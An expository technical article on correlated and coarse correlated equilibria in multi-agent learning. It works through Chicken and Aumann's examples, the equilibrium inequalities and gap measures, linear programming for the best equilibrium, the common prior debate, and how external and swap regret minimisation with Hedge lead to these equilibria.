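# Correlated and coarse correlated equilibria in multi-agent learning, and their need for a shared signal

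## Games, joint play and independent play

In game theory, a correlated equilibrium is a stable way for several players to act jointly, where their choices may depend on a common random signal. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a looser version. Both concepts come from economics and have become standard targets in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Simple learning algorithms reach these equilibria far more easily than the better-known Nash equilibrium, in which every player acts independently. However, the stability is a property of the joint play, so one agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) may be of little use without the common signal or the other agents.

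Suppose a team trains four driving policies together in a simulator and reports that training reached an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. This means that if the policies keep drawing on the randomness that linked them in training, no car would gain much by being the only one to switch to an independent policy. A colleague deciding whether the cars can go on the road probably wants to know whether they will have that common randomness there, and what happens when another company's car replaces one of the four. Very small games are enough to show why the reported equilibrium leaves these questions open.

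### Payoff matrices and Nash equilibrium

A payoff-matrix game consists of a set of players, a finite list of actions for each, and a payoff to every player for every combination of actions. The players choose once, at the same time. In Chicken, two drivers head for the same crossing and each either swerves or goes straight. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, gave the game these payoffs, with the row driver's first:

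| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A player can pick one action or use a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each of their actions. The player draws an action privately, so the draw carries no information about anyone else's. A best response is a strategy that earns as much as possible given what the others do. The best response is to go straight against a driver who always swerves, which earns 7 instead of 6, and to swerve against a driver who always goes straight, which earns 2 instead of 0.

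A Nash equilibrium is a set of independent strategies, one per player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing alone. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one. Chicken has three. In two of them, one driver swerves and gets 2 while the other goes straight and gets 7. In the third, each driver swerves with probability 2/3. Against such an opponent, swerving earns 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 2 = 14/3, or about 4.67, and going straight earns 2/3 × 7, which is also 14/3. Neither driver therefore gains by changing strategy, even though they crash one time in nine.

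The same driver can therefore earn 7, 2 or 4.67 depending on which Nash equilibrium the agents reach, so knowing that they have reached one is not enough to know how well they do.

### What a traffic light adds

Suppose a light at the crossing shows the row driver green and the column driver red half the time, and the reverse the other half. Green means go straight and red means give way. If both drivers obey, they never crash, they never both give way, and each goes straight half the time.

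The drivers cannot produce this pattern by tossing independent coins, however they weight them. If the row driver goes straight with probability $p$ and the column driver independently does so with probability $q$, they crash with probability $pq$. This is zero only if $p$ or $q$ is zero, which means at least one driver never goes, whereas the light lets each driver go half the time.

A joint distribution assigns a probability to every combination of the players' actions. A product distribution is the special case in which the players randomise independently, so the probability of a combination is the product of the individual probabilities. The light's pattern is a joint distribution that is not a product. A correlation device is anything that sends the players statistically linked signals before they act, such as a light, a human mediator or a random seed that several programs read. The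 action it signals to a player is that player's recommendation.

A marginal policy is one player's own action probabilities, read off a joint distribution by ignoring the others. Under the light, each driver's marginal policy is to go straight half the time. Quite different joint play has exactly the same marginals:

| Joint play | Both swerve | One goes, one yields | Crash | Average payoff per driver |
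|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Each driver tosses a fair coin | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3.75 |
| One coin tells both drivers the same thing | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 3 |

An evaluator who logs how often each car goes straight, one car at a time, would see no difference among the three rows. Running the first row's two marginal policies separately gives the second row. The cars crash again, and each regains an incentive to deviate, because always swerving against an opponent who tosses a fair coin earns 4 instead of 3.75.

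Trained neural networks have the same limit. *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (Lee, Na and colleagues, 2026) studies teams that learn from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. A central model first learns to generate joint actions for the whole team, and a second training stage then compresses it into separate policies, each acting on its own observations and its own random noise. A poorly trained central model can blend two valid ways of coordinating into an invalid one, and the paper's method fixes this. But even with a well-trained central model, independent policies cannot in general reproduce a pattern in which two agents must choose opposite actions, as in the traffic light example. The paper also tests a variant in which all the agents read part of their noise from a common source while acting, which lets them settle on the same plan without exchanging observations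 or actions.

Correlation by itself does not make play stable. Aumann illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 6 while the cooperator gets 0. If both players watch a fair coin that decides which of them defects while the other cooperates, each averages 3, which no pair of mixed strategies can give to both. But the player chosen to cooperate would do better by defecting, so the scheme is not stable.

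The traffic light passes the same test. A driver who sees red knows that the other has green, and gets 2 by swerving but 0 by going. A driver who sees green knows that the other will swerve, and gets 7 by going but 6 by swerving. The light therefore produces a correlated equilibrium, which is a joint distribution over actions where no player gains by disobeying their own recommendation after seeing it. A coarse correlated equilibrium requires only that no player gains by switching to one fixed action before seeing a recommendation.

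With these payoffs, the light gives each driver 4.5, slightly less than the 4.67 of the mixed Nash equilibrium. Aumann's own device for Chicken picks one of the three crash-free outcomes with equal probability and tells each driver only their own move. It gives each driver 5, and no averaging over the game's Nash equilibria gives both drivers that much.

### What a player can guarantee alone

A player may care more about the worst case than about incentives. A player's security value is the highest expected payoff the player can guarantee whatever the others do. It equals $\max_{\pi_i}\min_{\pi_{-i}} u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})$, where $\pi_i$ is the player's own strategy, $\pi_{-i}$ is the strategies of everyone else and $u_i$ is the player's expected payoff.

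In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that, in such a game, the highest payoff the first player can guarantee equals the lowest payoff to which the second player can limit the first. This number is called the value of the game, and a Nash equilibrium strategy guarantees it against any opponent. To see why, let $v$ be the row player's payoff in a Nash equilibrium. The column player cannot gain by deviating from the equilibrium, and because the game is zero-sum, this means that the row player's equilibrium strategy earns at least $v$ against every opponent. No other strategy can guarantee more, because the column player's equilibrium strategy limits the row player to at most $v$.

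In matching pennies, the standard example, two players each show a coin. One wins if the faces match, and the other wins if they differ. A player who shows heads or tails with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent.

In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a reference work that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning, Garrido-Merchán (2026) states that no part of the minimax result holds outside zero-sum games. In Chicken, for example, a driver who always swerves is sure of at least 2. No strategy guarantees more, because a driver can earn at most 2 against an opponent who always goes straight. Against that opponent, the mixed Nash strategy, which swerves with probability 2/3, earns only 4/3, and the Nash strategy of going straight earns 0. Two drivers can even crash while both play Nash strategies, if each follows the equilibrium in which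 the other swerves.

The "two-player" condition matters as much as the "zero-sum" condition. Chicken becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a bystander who takes no action and whose payoff is minus the sum of the drivers' payoffs, but nothing changes for the drivers.

A Nash policy for a two-player zero-sum game such as chess can be used against unfamiliar opponents. In most other games, even a Nash policy's performance depends on the other players' policies, and the performance of a policy taken from a correlated equilibrium also depends on the shared signal.

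### Games with states, and self-play

Driving is a long sequence of choices, each of which changes the situation for the next. A Markov game models this kind of problem. At every step the agents see a state, choose actions together, collect payoffs and move to a new state, with probabilities that depend on all their actions. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy in such a game as a probability for each action in each state at each step. As before, agents randomise independently under a product policy, while a joint policy may correlate their actions. A Nash equilibrium is a product policy in which no agent can raise its expected total payoff by changing only its own policy.

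The signal can last much longer in a Markov game than at a crossing. *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2025) defines correlated policies in which one random draw influences every player's decisions from the first step of an episode to the last. Two agents may then look coordinated for hundreds of steps without visibly communicating, because their decisions depend on the same draw.

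Most multi-agent training is self-play, in which the learner's partners and opponents are copies of itself or fellow learners. According to Garrido-Merchán, such a run usually converges to a coarse correlated equilibrium. A training method described as "decentralised" may still produce a result that needs a shared signal. The agents in *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* (2026) never observe one another's actions, payoffs or policies and need no communication while they learn, but the equilibria the method aims for still allow correlation "through a common random signal".

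### Origins, and why learning research turned to these concepts

Aumann (1974) introduced the idea behind correlated equilibrium in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, though he mainly wanted to know what happens when players base their choices on events whose probabilities they may disagree about, such as horse races. In a fifty-year retrospective that reuses Aumann's title, Forges and Ray (2024) point out that the name comes from Robert Rosenthal, who introduced it the same year.

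Aumann's second paper, from 1987, gave the concept its best-known justification. Nash equilibrium seems to assume that players know one another's strategies, and Aumann saw little reason why they should. He assumed instead that players share the same prior beliefs and that each always chooses the best action given what that player knows. Their play then forms a correlated equilibrium. The argument needs no mediator, because private information of any kind can correlate the players' actions.

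Coarse correlated equilibrium goes back to *Strategically zero-sum games* (1978), in which Moulin and Vial studied when correlation can improve on Nash equilibrium. In their scheme, each player either commits to follow a correlating device before it draws, or stays out and chooses an action alone. In one of their examples, the only correlated equilibrium gives each player a payoff of 3, while their scheme gives each player 4. Separately, on the learning side, James Hannan studied repeated play in 1957 and asked whether a player could do as well over time as the best single action in hindsight. Game theorists later rediscovered Moulin and Vial's concept through this line of work and called it the Hannan set. According to Forges and Ray, the present name dates from a 2004 book by Peyton Young.

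Learning researchers took up both concepts largely because Nash equilibria are hard to compute. Finding one is PPAD-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in PPAD, a large class of problems that always have a solution but no known fast general method for finding one. *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (2026) builds on a 2009 theorem of Chen, Deng and Teng about two-player games with $r$ actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1. The theorem shows that even finding strategies from which neither player can gain more than $1/r$ by deviating is PPAD-hard. By contrast, the correlated equilibria of a game written out as a payoff table are the solutions of a list of linear inequalities, so a standard linear program finds one quickly.

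That contrast holds for payoff tables but not for all games. In *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria*, Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues proved in October 2026 that computing a correlated equilibrium is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in polytope games. In these games, a strategy is a point in a region bounded by linear constraints, and the number of pure strategies can be enormous. The result applies when the answer must be very accurate and must explicitly list a manageable number of strategy combinations. It does not cover coarse correlated equilibrium.

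An equilibrium that is easy to compute is also not necessarily easy to use. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, list three drawbacks of correlated and coarse correlated equilibria. A game may have very many of them, with no obvious way to choose. Some include actions that are worse than an alternative whatever the other players do. The players also need some form of coordination to carry them out.

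## How to check whether a joint distribution is a correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium

A driver can check whether to obey the traffic light in two steps, one for red and one for green. The same check works for any joint distribution over the actions in a payoff table, using a finite list of linear inequalities. Each inequality rules out one way a player might gain by departing from the device's plan. The lists for correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium differ because players can depart at different moments.

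### The inequalities

Write $a$ for a joint action, $a_i$ for player $i$'s part of it and $a_{-i}$ for everyone else's part. Let $p(a)$ be the probability that the device picks $a$. Suppose that player $i$ plays $b_i$ whenever the device recommends $a_i$, and that everyone else obeys. The player's expected gain is

$$G_i(a_i,b_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}p(a_i,a_{-i})\,\bigl[u_i(b_i,a_{-i})-u_i(a_i,a_{-i})\bigr].$$

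The bracket is the player's gain from switching when the others make one choice, and $p$ weights that gain by how often the choice occurs together with the recommendation $a_i$. The distribution $p$ is a correlated equilibrium (CE) if $G_i(a_i,b_i)\le 0$ for every player and every pair of that player's actions.

A player who has just heard $a_i$ would reason with conditional probabilities, which are these weights divided by the overall chance of hearing $a_i$. Aumann shows in his 1987 paper that multiplying by that chance does not change which choice is better. The multiplication also makes the condition linear in $p$.

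A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) has to survive only a player who refuses the device in advance and always plays one fixed action $b_i$. For every player and every $b_i$,

$$\sum_{a}p(a)\,u_i(b_i,a_{-i})\;\le\;\sum_{a}p(a)\,u_i(a).$$

The right side is the player's payoff when everyone follows the device's recommendations. The left side is the player's payoff when only that player opts out. Because the player has heard no recommendation, this payoff is computed from the others' overall action frequencies.

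For a fixed $b_i$, the sum of $G_i(a_i,b_i)$ over every recommendation $a_i$ equals the left side of the CCE inequality minus the right side. In a CE, no term is positive, so the sum cannot be positive and every CE is also a CCE. The converse fails because a sum can be negative while one of its terms is positive.

Correlated equilibria (CE) and coarse correlated equilibria (CCE) coincide whenever every player has exactly two actions, however many players there are. In Chicken, for example, a driver might consider always swerving. This changes nothing when the light signals swerve, so that term of the CCE inequality is zero. The only remaining term is for swerving when the light signals straight, which gives one of the CE inequalities. Chicken therefore cannot show the difference between the two concepts, and an example that does needs a player with at least three actions.

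### A game that passes both tests

Aumann's 1974 paper contains this game, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6, 6 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |
| **Middle** | 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 3, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

The four corners are Chicken, and the middle row and column give each player a third option. Forges and Ray list three Nash equilibria, which give each player an expected payoff of 4, 14/3 and 56/23 respectively. Aumann's device picks the same three cells as in Chicken, (top, left), (top, right) and (bottom, left), with probability 1/3 each. It again gives each player an expected payoff of 5, more than in any of these Nash equilibria.

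A row player who hears "top" knows that the column player is equally likely to have heard "left" or "right". Playing top then earns 4 on average, while bottom earns 3.5 and middle 1.5. A row player who hears "bottom" knows that the column player heard "left", so bottom earns 7, top 6 and middle 0. Following the recommendation is best in both cases. The game is symmetric, so the same holds for the column player, and the distribution is a correlated equilibrium.

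The values of $G$ for the row player contain both tests at once:

| Row player hears | Plays top | Plays middle | Plays bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | −5/3 | −1/3 |
| Middle (never sent) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | −1/3 | −7/3 | 0 |
| **Total: refuses the device** | −1/3 | −4 | −1/3 |

The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no entry in the body of the table is positive, and a coarse correlated equilibrium if no total is positive. Here no entry or total is positive, so it is both.

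### A game that passes only one

Moulin and Vial's example, in the version that Forges and Ray reprint, separates the two concepts:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **Middle** | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

The device picks each of the three diagonal cells with probability 1/3, so the row player averages (3 + 7 + 2)/3 = 4, and so does the column player. A row player who refuses the device faces left, centre and right equally often. Always playing top or always playing middle then earns 8/3, and always playing bottom earns 1. The column player's best fixed action also earns 8/3. Neither player gains by refusing, so the distribution is a CCE.

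| Row player hears | Plays top | Plays middle | Plays bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | −2/3 | −2/3 |
| Middle | −2 | 0 | −7/3 |
| Bottom | **+2/3** | −2/3 | 0 |
| **Total: refuses the device** | −4/3 | −4/3 | −3 |

The positive entry shows why it is not a CE. A row player who hears "bottom" knows that the column player heard "right", and gets 4 by playing top instead of 2 by obeying. In the total for "top", the large loss from disobeying "middle" outweighs this gain. Similarly, a column player who hears "centre" gets 2 by obeying but would get 4 by playing left.

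The scheme therefore works only because the players commit before the draw, and the device then carries out the drawn actions for everyone who accepted it. A company whose central software steers all its cars directly has that kind of commitment, but a policy that reads its recommendation and then chooses for itself does not, and it would learn to disobey in this game. If the players can disobey, the only equilibrium left is (top, left), where each player gets 3. Top gives the row player more than bottom whatever the column player does, and eliminating bottom then rules out the other alternatives in turn.

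### How far a distribution is from equilibrium

Learning algorithms almost never satisfy the inequalities exactly, so a tester needs to measure how badly a distribution fails. The CCE gap is the most that any player could gain by refusing the device. The CE gap is the most that any player could gain by choosing, for each recommendation, the best action to play in its place:

$$\text{CCE gap}=\max_i\,\max\Bigl(0,\;\max_{b_i}\sum_{a_i}G_i(a_i,b_i)\Bigr),\qquad \text{CE gap}=\max_i\,\sum_{a_i}\max_{b_i}G_i(a_i,b_i).$$

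In the tables of $G$, the CCE gap is the largest column total and the CE gap is the sum of the largest entries in each row, each taken for the player who gains most. The first formula includes a zero because every fixed action may be strictly worse than accepting the device, as in Moulin and Vial's game, where the largest column total is −4/3. *The concentration game* (2026) keeps the negative number and uses it as a signed distance. The CE gap cannot be negative, because a player can always follow the recommendations. It is also never smaller than the CCE gap, because playing one fixed action after every recommendation is one of the deviations it allows.

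A distribution can have a CCE gap of zero and still be far from a correlated equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, where a win pays 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, suppose a device recommends the same action to both players, choosing each of the three with probability 1/3. Both players earn 0, and any fixed action also earns 0 against an opponent who plays each action a third of the time, so the CCE gap is zero. But each player can infer the other's action from their own recommendation, and a player who plays the action that beats it wins every round if the other follows the recommendation.

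Garrido-Merchán, who gives this example, therefore recommends reporting the largest gain from switching to a fixed action when the target is a CCE, and the largest gain from replacing recommendations when it is a CE. He puts the gain in this example at 1/3 per round, but that is for a player who disobeys only "rock". A player who replaces all three recommendations gains 1.

This discrepancy matters when comparing published numbers. Marris, Muller and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers*, warn that the literature uses two definitions of an approximate correlated equilibrium. They use the one that is easier to compute with, which limits each $G_i(a_i,b_i)$ separately to $\epsilon$. A player with $k$ actions may then gain up to $k\epsilon$ in total. A tester may also want to know how much a player can expect to gain by disobeying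 a particular recommendation after hearing it, which is $G_i(a_i,b_i)$ divided by the probability of that recommendation.

| Joint distribution | CCE gap | Largest single $G_i$ | CE gap | Largest gain after one recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann's three cells | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moulin and Vial's diagonal | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, always tied | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

The last column can matter most for rare events. If a car gets a certain recommendation once in a thousand trips and would gain 50 by ignoring it, this adds only 0.05 to the CE gap, but the car will probably ignore the recommendation when it comes.

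These checks assume that the tester knows the payoffs. If the payoffs come from a model fitted to recorded play, the model's errors affect the computed gap. *Rank Without an Oracle* (2026) bounds the true CCE gap by the gap that the model predicts plus two error terms. These are the model's typical error on the joint distribution being tested and its typical error when one player switches to a fixed action while the others keep following that distribution. Logs of agents that mostly followed the distribution may contain very few such deviations, so the bound can be loose for the deviations that the test must evaluate. The paper also warns that these bounds do not reliably rank candidate distributions, because one with a lower bound may still have a larger true gap.

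In a game with several steps, a tester can check one step at a time. *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares each player's estimated value at a step with the values of obeying and of the best deviation at that step. The CCE gap of the whole policy is at most twice the sum of the errors over all steps, so small errors can add up to a large gap in a long game.

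### Why recommendations are enough

Real devices rarely recommend actions. A traffic light shows a colour, a random seed is a number, and two traders may read the same news. Aumann's original device for the first 3×3 game draws A, B or C with equal probability. The row player learns only whether the letter was A, and the column player learns only whether it was C. In equilibrium, the row player plays bottom on A and top otherwise, and the column player plays right on C and left otherwise. The letter A therefore leads to (bottom, left), B to (top, left) and C to (top, right), the three cells from before.

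Private recommendations can reproduce the equilibrium outcomes of any correlating device, a result called the canonical representation. Given any device and an equilibrium under it, a mediator can draw joint actions with the same frequencies and tell each player only their own action. A player who hears $a_i$ may know less than before, because several different signals may have led to $a_i$. But $a_i$ was a best choice after each of those signals, so it is also a best choice on average over them, and the player obeys. Every joint distribution that a device can support in equilibrium therefore satisfies the CE inequalities. Game theorists call the general form of this argument the revelation principle.

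A tester can therefore work with joint action frequencies and ignore the signals. But if the agents see more than their own recommendation, the log may pass the CE test even though they have a reason to disobey. In Aumann's game, a row player who could see that the letter was B would know that the column player would play left, and would switch from top to bottom to get 7 instead of 6.

### The set of equilibria and the best one in it

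Each inequality cuts the space of joint distributions along a flat boundary, so the correlated equilibria of a game form a convex polytope, a solid with flat sides and corners. Any average of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium, since a public coin toss can decide which of the two to use. The polytope can be complicated even in small games, and *On the dimensions of correlated equilibrium polytopes of generic games* (2026) describes one with two players and three actions each whose polytope has 79 corners and 16 sides. Only one corner gives every cell of the table a positive probability, and it is the game's only Nash equilibrium in which both players use all their actions.

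The CE polytope is never empty, because Nash's theorem guarantees a Nash equilibrium and every Nash equilibrium is a CE. A Nash equilibrium is a product distribution, and it satisfies the CE inequalities because players who randomise independently learn nothing about the others from their own action. Sergiu Hart and David Schmeidler found a more direct proof in 1989, and Papadimitriou and Roughgarden turned a version of it into an algorithm in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games* (2008).

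The proof assigns an arbitrary non-negative weight to each deviation in which player $i$ is told to play $a_i$ but plays $b_i$ instead. For each player, the weights define a random walk that jumps from $a_i$ to $b_i$ at a rate equal to the weight. If all players independently choose actions according to their walk's long-run frequencies, the weighted gains from deviating add up to zero, because each walk enters every action as often as it leaves it. So for any weights, some distribution makes the weighted sum of gains zero. By linear programming duality, a single distribution therefore satisfies all the inequalities at once.

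The CE conditions are linear inequalities in $p$ and the total expected payoff is linear in $p$, so a standard linear programming solver can find the CE with the highest total. For Chicken, the linear program is small enough to solve by hand. Write $p_{SS}$ for the probability that both drivers swerve, $p_{SG}$ and $p_{GS}$ for the two outcomes in which one swerves and the other goes, with the row driver's action first, and $p_{GG}$ for a crash. A driver who is told to swerve but goes instead gains 1 if the other swerves and loses 2 if the other goes. Going instead must not raise the driver's expected payoff, so $p_{SS}\le 2p_{SG}$ for the row driver and $p_{SS}\le 2p_{GS}$ for the column driver.

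The drivers' payoffs total 12 if both swerve, 9 if only one does and 0 if they crash. The plan with the highest expected total therefore rules out a crash and has both drivers swerve as often as the inequalities allow, which is half the time. Each driver goes while the other swerves a quarter of the time. The expected total is 10.5, as Garrido-Merchán also finds, compared with 9.33 for the mixed Nash equilibrium and 10 for Aumann's device.

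This optimum is sensitive to small errors in the payoffs. A driver who hears "swerve" earns 14/3 whether they obey or not, so if the true payoff for going past a yielding driver is 7.1 and not 7, the driver gains by disobeying. Under Aumann's device, the same driver earns 4 by swerving and 3.5 by going, so an error that small would not make disobeying worthwhile. In general, some constraints hold with equality at a linear program's optimum, so a designer who is unsure of the payoffs should require a margin. Marris and colleagues do this by requiring every disobedience to lose at least a set amount. In their version of the traffic-light game, the largest possible margin leads to the 50–50 light.

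Maximizing the total payoff also doesn't determine how the players should share it. In Marris and colleagues' game, the equilibrium in which the row player always goes has the same total as the fair light, so a solver may return either. They propose choosing the CE that spreads its probability most evenly over the joint actions, which is always unique. The players still have to agree on the selection rule before any device can help them.

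In larger games, the CE with the highest total payoff is usually not a Nash equilibrium. According to *Extreme Equilibria* (2026), for almost every choice of payoffs, no Nash equilibrium in which three or more players randomise has the highest total payoff of any CE. Shifting the joint probabilities of such a Nash equilibrium slightly in either of two opposite directions still gives a CE, and one of the shifts raises the total.

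The size of the table limits the method. Ten agents with five actions each have only 200 CE inequalities but almost ten million joint actions, each with its own probability. Many such games have a compact description, for example when each agent's payoff depends only on a few neighbours. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden's algorithm finds some CE quickly for a broad class of them. This CE is a mixture of a manageable number of product distributions, so the device only has to draw which product to use, and each player then randomises alone. They also prove that finding the best CE is NP-hard, and so probably infeasible at scale, for most of the classes they study.

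### What the device stands for

So far the device has been a real object, such as a light or a mediator. In Aumann's 1987 argument, which needs no mediator, $p$ can instead describe what the players believe.

The players share a common prior over a set of possible states of the world. Each state specifies everything that anyone is unsure about, including which action each player takes. Every player knows their own action and has some information that narrows down the state. The common prior determines the probability of each joint action, which gives $p$. The proof that $p$ is a CE uses the averaging argument behind the canonical representation, with private knowledge in place of the signals. Conversely, any CE arises from a model in which each player knows only their own recommendation.

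On this reading, players don't have to randomize. In matching pennies, each player knows which face they will show, and the probabilities describe the other player's uncertainty. Correlation can also come from uncertainty. In one of Aumann's examples, players 1 and 2 will certainly coordinate on one of two plans, and player 3 considers both equally likely. All three earn 2, while no mixed Nash equilibrium gives anyone more than 1. Players 1 and 2 need not have talked, since they may have gone to the same business school, and player 3 may not know what it teaches.

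The model assumes that everyone is rational in every state, which makes their rationality common knowledge (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on). It also assumes a common prior, which Aumann says is the only part of the model that does not follow from the Bayesian approach. He defends this assumption by arguing that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities, so differences in belief should come from differences in information.

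Others find this too strong. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls the common prior assumption controversial and stresses that Aumann's claim depends on it. Frahm (2016), in *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict*, denies that Bayesian rationality necessarily leads to correlated equilibrium.

Aumann shows that without a common prior, both players in a zero-sum game can rationally expect to gain. In his two-player example, the only sensible outcome pays the row player 1 and the column player −1. Each player also has two riskier actions, and when both players use them, the row player wins 9 if their choices match and loses 9 if they differ. If the row player believes the choices will match with probability 2/3, and the column player believes they will differ with probability 2/3, each expects to earn 3, so it is rational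 for each to choose a riskier action.

Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, work out what common knowledge of rationality implies without a common prior. The players can use exactly the actions that survive repeated deletion of every action that is worse than some alternative, whatever the others do with their remaining actions. These are also the actions played in a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which players may have different priors but each must still choose optimally after any information, even information they had thought impossible. With a common prior, Aumann's result applies and the distribution of play is a CE.

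How much is lost depends on the game. In Moulin and Vial's game, the deletions leave only (top, left), so rational players play it with or without a common prior. In Chicken, the deletions remove nothing, so two drivers who are each sure that the other will swerve can both rationally go straight. With a common prior, the CE inequalities limit the probability of a crash to at most 1/5. A driver who hears "go" must believe the other is at least twice as likely to swerve as to go, so $p_{GS}$ and $p_{SG}$ are each at least $2p_{GG}$.

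Brandenburger, Dekel and Geanakoplos prove that, as far as players' decisions are concerned, having different priors is interchangeable with sharing a prior but making mistakes in processing information. Two driving policies from different companies could violate Aumann's assumptions in either way, since they learned from different simulators and each reads its sensors imperfectly. Without a real signal between them, the 1/5 limit on crashes does not hold until their designers establish a common prior.

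## Choosing a regret measure and what self-play then produces

The CCE gap and the CE gap measure how much a player could gain by departing from a joint distribution. Regret measures how much a player could have gained by acting differently in rounds already played. If the joint distribution is the average of play over those rounds, each gap equals the corresponding average regret per round. A team can therefore steer training towards a CE or a CCE by choosing which regret its agents minimise.

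### External and swap regret

Suppose several learners play the same payoff-table game for $T$ rounds. In round $t$ one player uses the mixed strategy $p_t$, and $r_t(a)$ is the expected payoff of action $a$ against the strategies that the others use in that round. External regret compares the player's average payoff with that of the best single action:

$$\text{ExtReg}=\max_{b}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl[r_t(b)-\sum_a p_t(a)\,r_t(a)\Bigr].$$

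Swap regret compares it with the best replacement rule $\phi$, which names a substitute for each action and applies it wherever the player used that action:

$$\text{SwapReg}=\max_{\phi}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_a p_t(a)\bigl[r_t(\phi(a))-r_t(a)\bigr].$$

Swap regret is never smaller than external regret, for the same reason that the CE gap is never smaller than the CCE gap.

Peng and Rubinstein (2023), in *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*, trace swap regret to research on weather forecasting. Suppose it rains on 40% of the days when a forecaster announces a 70% chance. Replacing every "70%" with "40%" would have improved the forecaster's record, and swap regret measures that improvement. The forecaster may still have beaten every constant forecast, and so have no external regret.

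Papers report regret either as a total over all rounds or as an average per round, which is the total divided by $T$. Peng and Rubinstein use the total, while Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2023), in *From External to Swap Regret 2.0*, use the average, as the formulas here do.

### Why low regret gives an equilibrium

Let $\pi_t$ be the product of the players' strategies in round $t$, and let $\bar\sigma=\frac1T\sum_t\pi_t$ be the average joint play. If player $i$ always played $b$ while the others followed $\bar\sigma$, the gain would be

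$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\bar\sigma}\bigl[u_i(b,a_{-i})-u_i(a)\bigr]=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl[r_t(b)-\sum_{a_i}p_t(a_i)\,r_t(a_i)\Bigr]\le\text{ExtReg}_i.$$

If every player's external regret is at most $\epsilon$, no player gains more than $\epsilon$ by refusing the device, so $\bar\sigma$ is an $\epsilon$-CCE. Replacing $b$ with $\phi(a_i)$ shows that if every player's swap regret is at most $\epsilon$, then $\bar\sigma$ is an $\epsilon$-CE.

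The proof works because a player's gain is linear in the joint distribution, so the gain under the average of the rounds' distributions equals the average of the gains in each round. The proof does not depend on the number of players, the kind of game or the learning algorithm, and the players' strategies need not converge. The same argument fails for Nash equilibrium, which requires a product distribution, because an average of product distributions is usually not a product distribution.

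Each player needs to know only their own payoffs, and estimates of these are enough. In Peng and Rubinstein's version, the players sample one another's strategies to estimate what each action would have earned. If every estimate is within $\delta$ of the true payoff, the gap grows by at most $2\delta$.

### Hedge, step by step

Many simple algorithms have low external regret against any sequence of payoffs. Hedge, also known as multiplicative weights, is the standard example. With $n$ actions, payoffs between 0 and 1 and a learning rate $\eta$, the player does the following:

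1. Give every action a score of 0.
2. In each round, play action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\eta\,\times\,\text{score}(a)}$.
3. After the round, add to each action's score the payoff it would have earned, including the actions not played, and return to step 2.

With ten actions and $\eta=0.2$, the player starts with a 10% chance of playing each. If one action has a payoff of 1 in every round and the others have 0, its probability rises to about 12% after one round and 86% after twenty. The player shifts towards actions that have done well, but every action keeps some probability.

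The regret bound comes from tracking one number, the sum $W$ of the weights $e^{\eta\,\times\,\text{score}}$, which starts at $n$. In round $t$, $W$ grows by the factor $\sum_a p_t(a)e^{\eta r_t(a)}$. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities, limits this factor to $e^{\eta g_t+\eta^2/8}$, where $g_t$ is the player's expected payoff in that round. After $T$ rounds $W$ is therefore at most $n\,e^{\eta\sum_t g_t+\eta^2T/8}$. But $W$ is also at least the weight of the best action, $e^{\eta\,\times\,\text{best score}}$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\eta$ gives

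$$\text{best score}-\sum_t g_t\;\le\;\frac{\ln n}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The choice $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln n/T}$ makes the right side as small as possible, $\sqrt{T\ln n/2}$. The average external regret is then at most $\sqrt{\ln n/(2T)}$.

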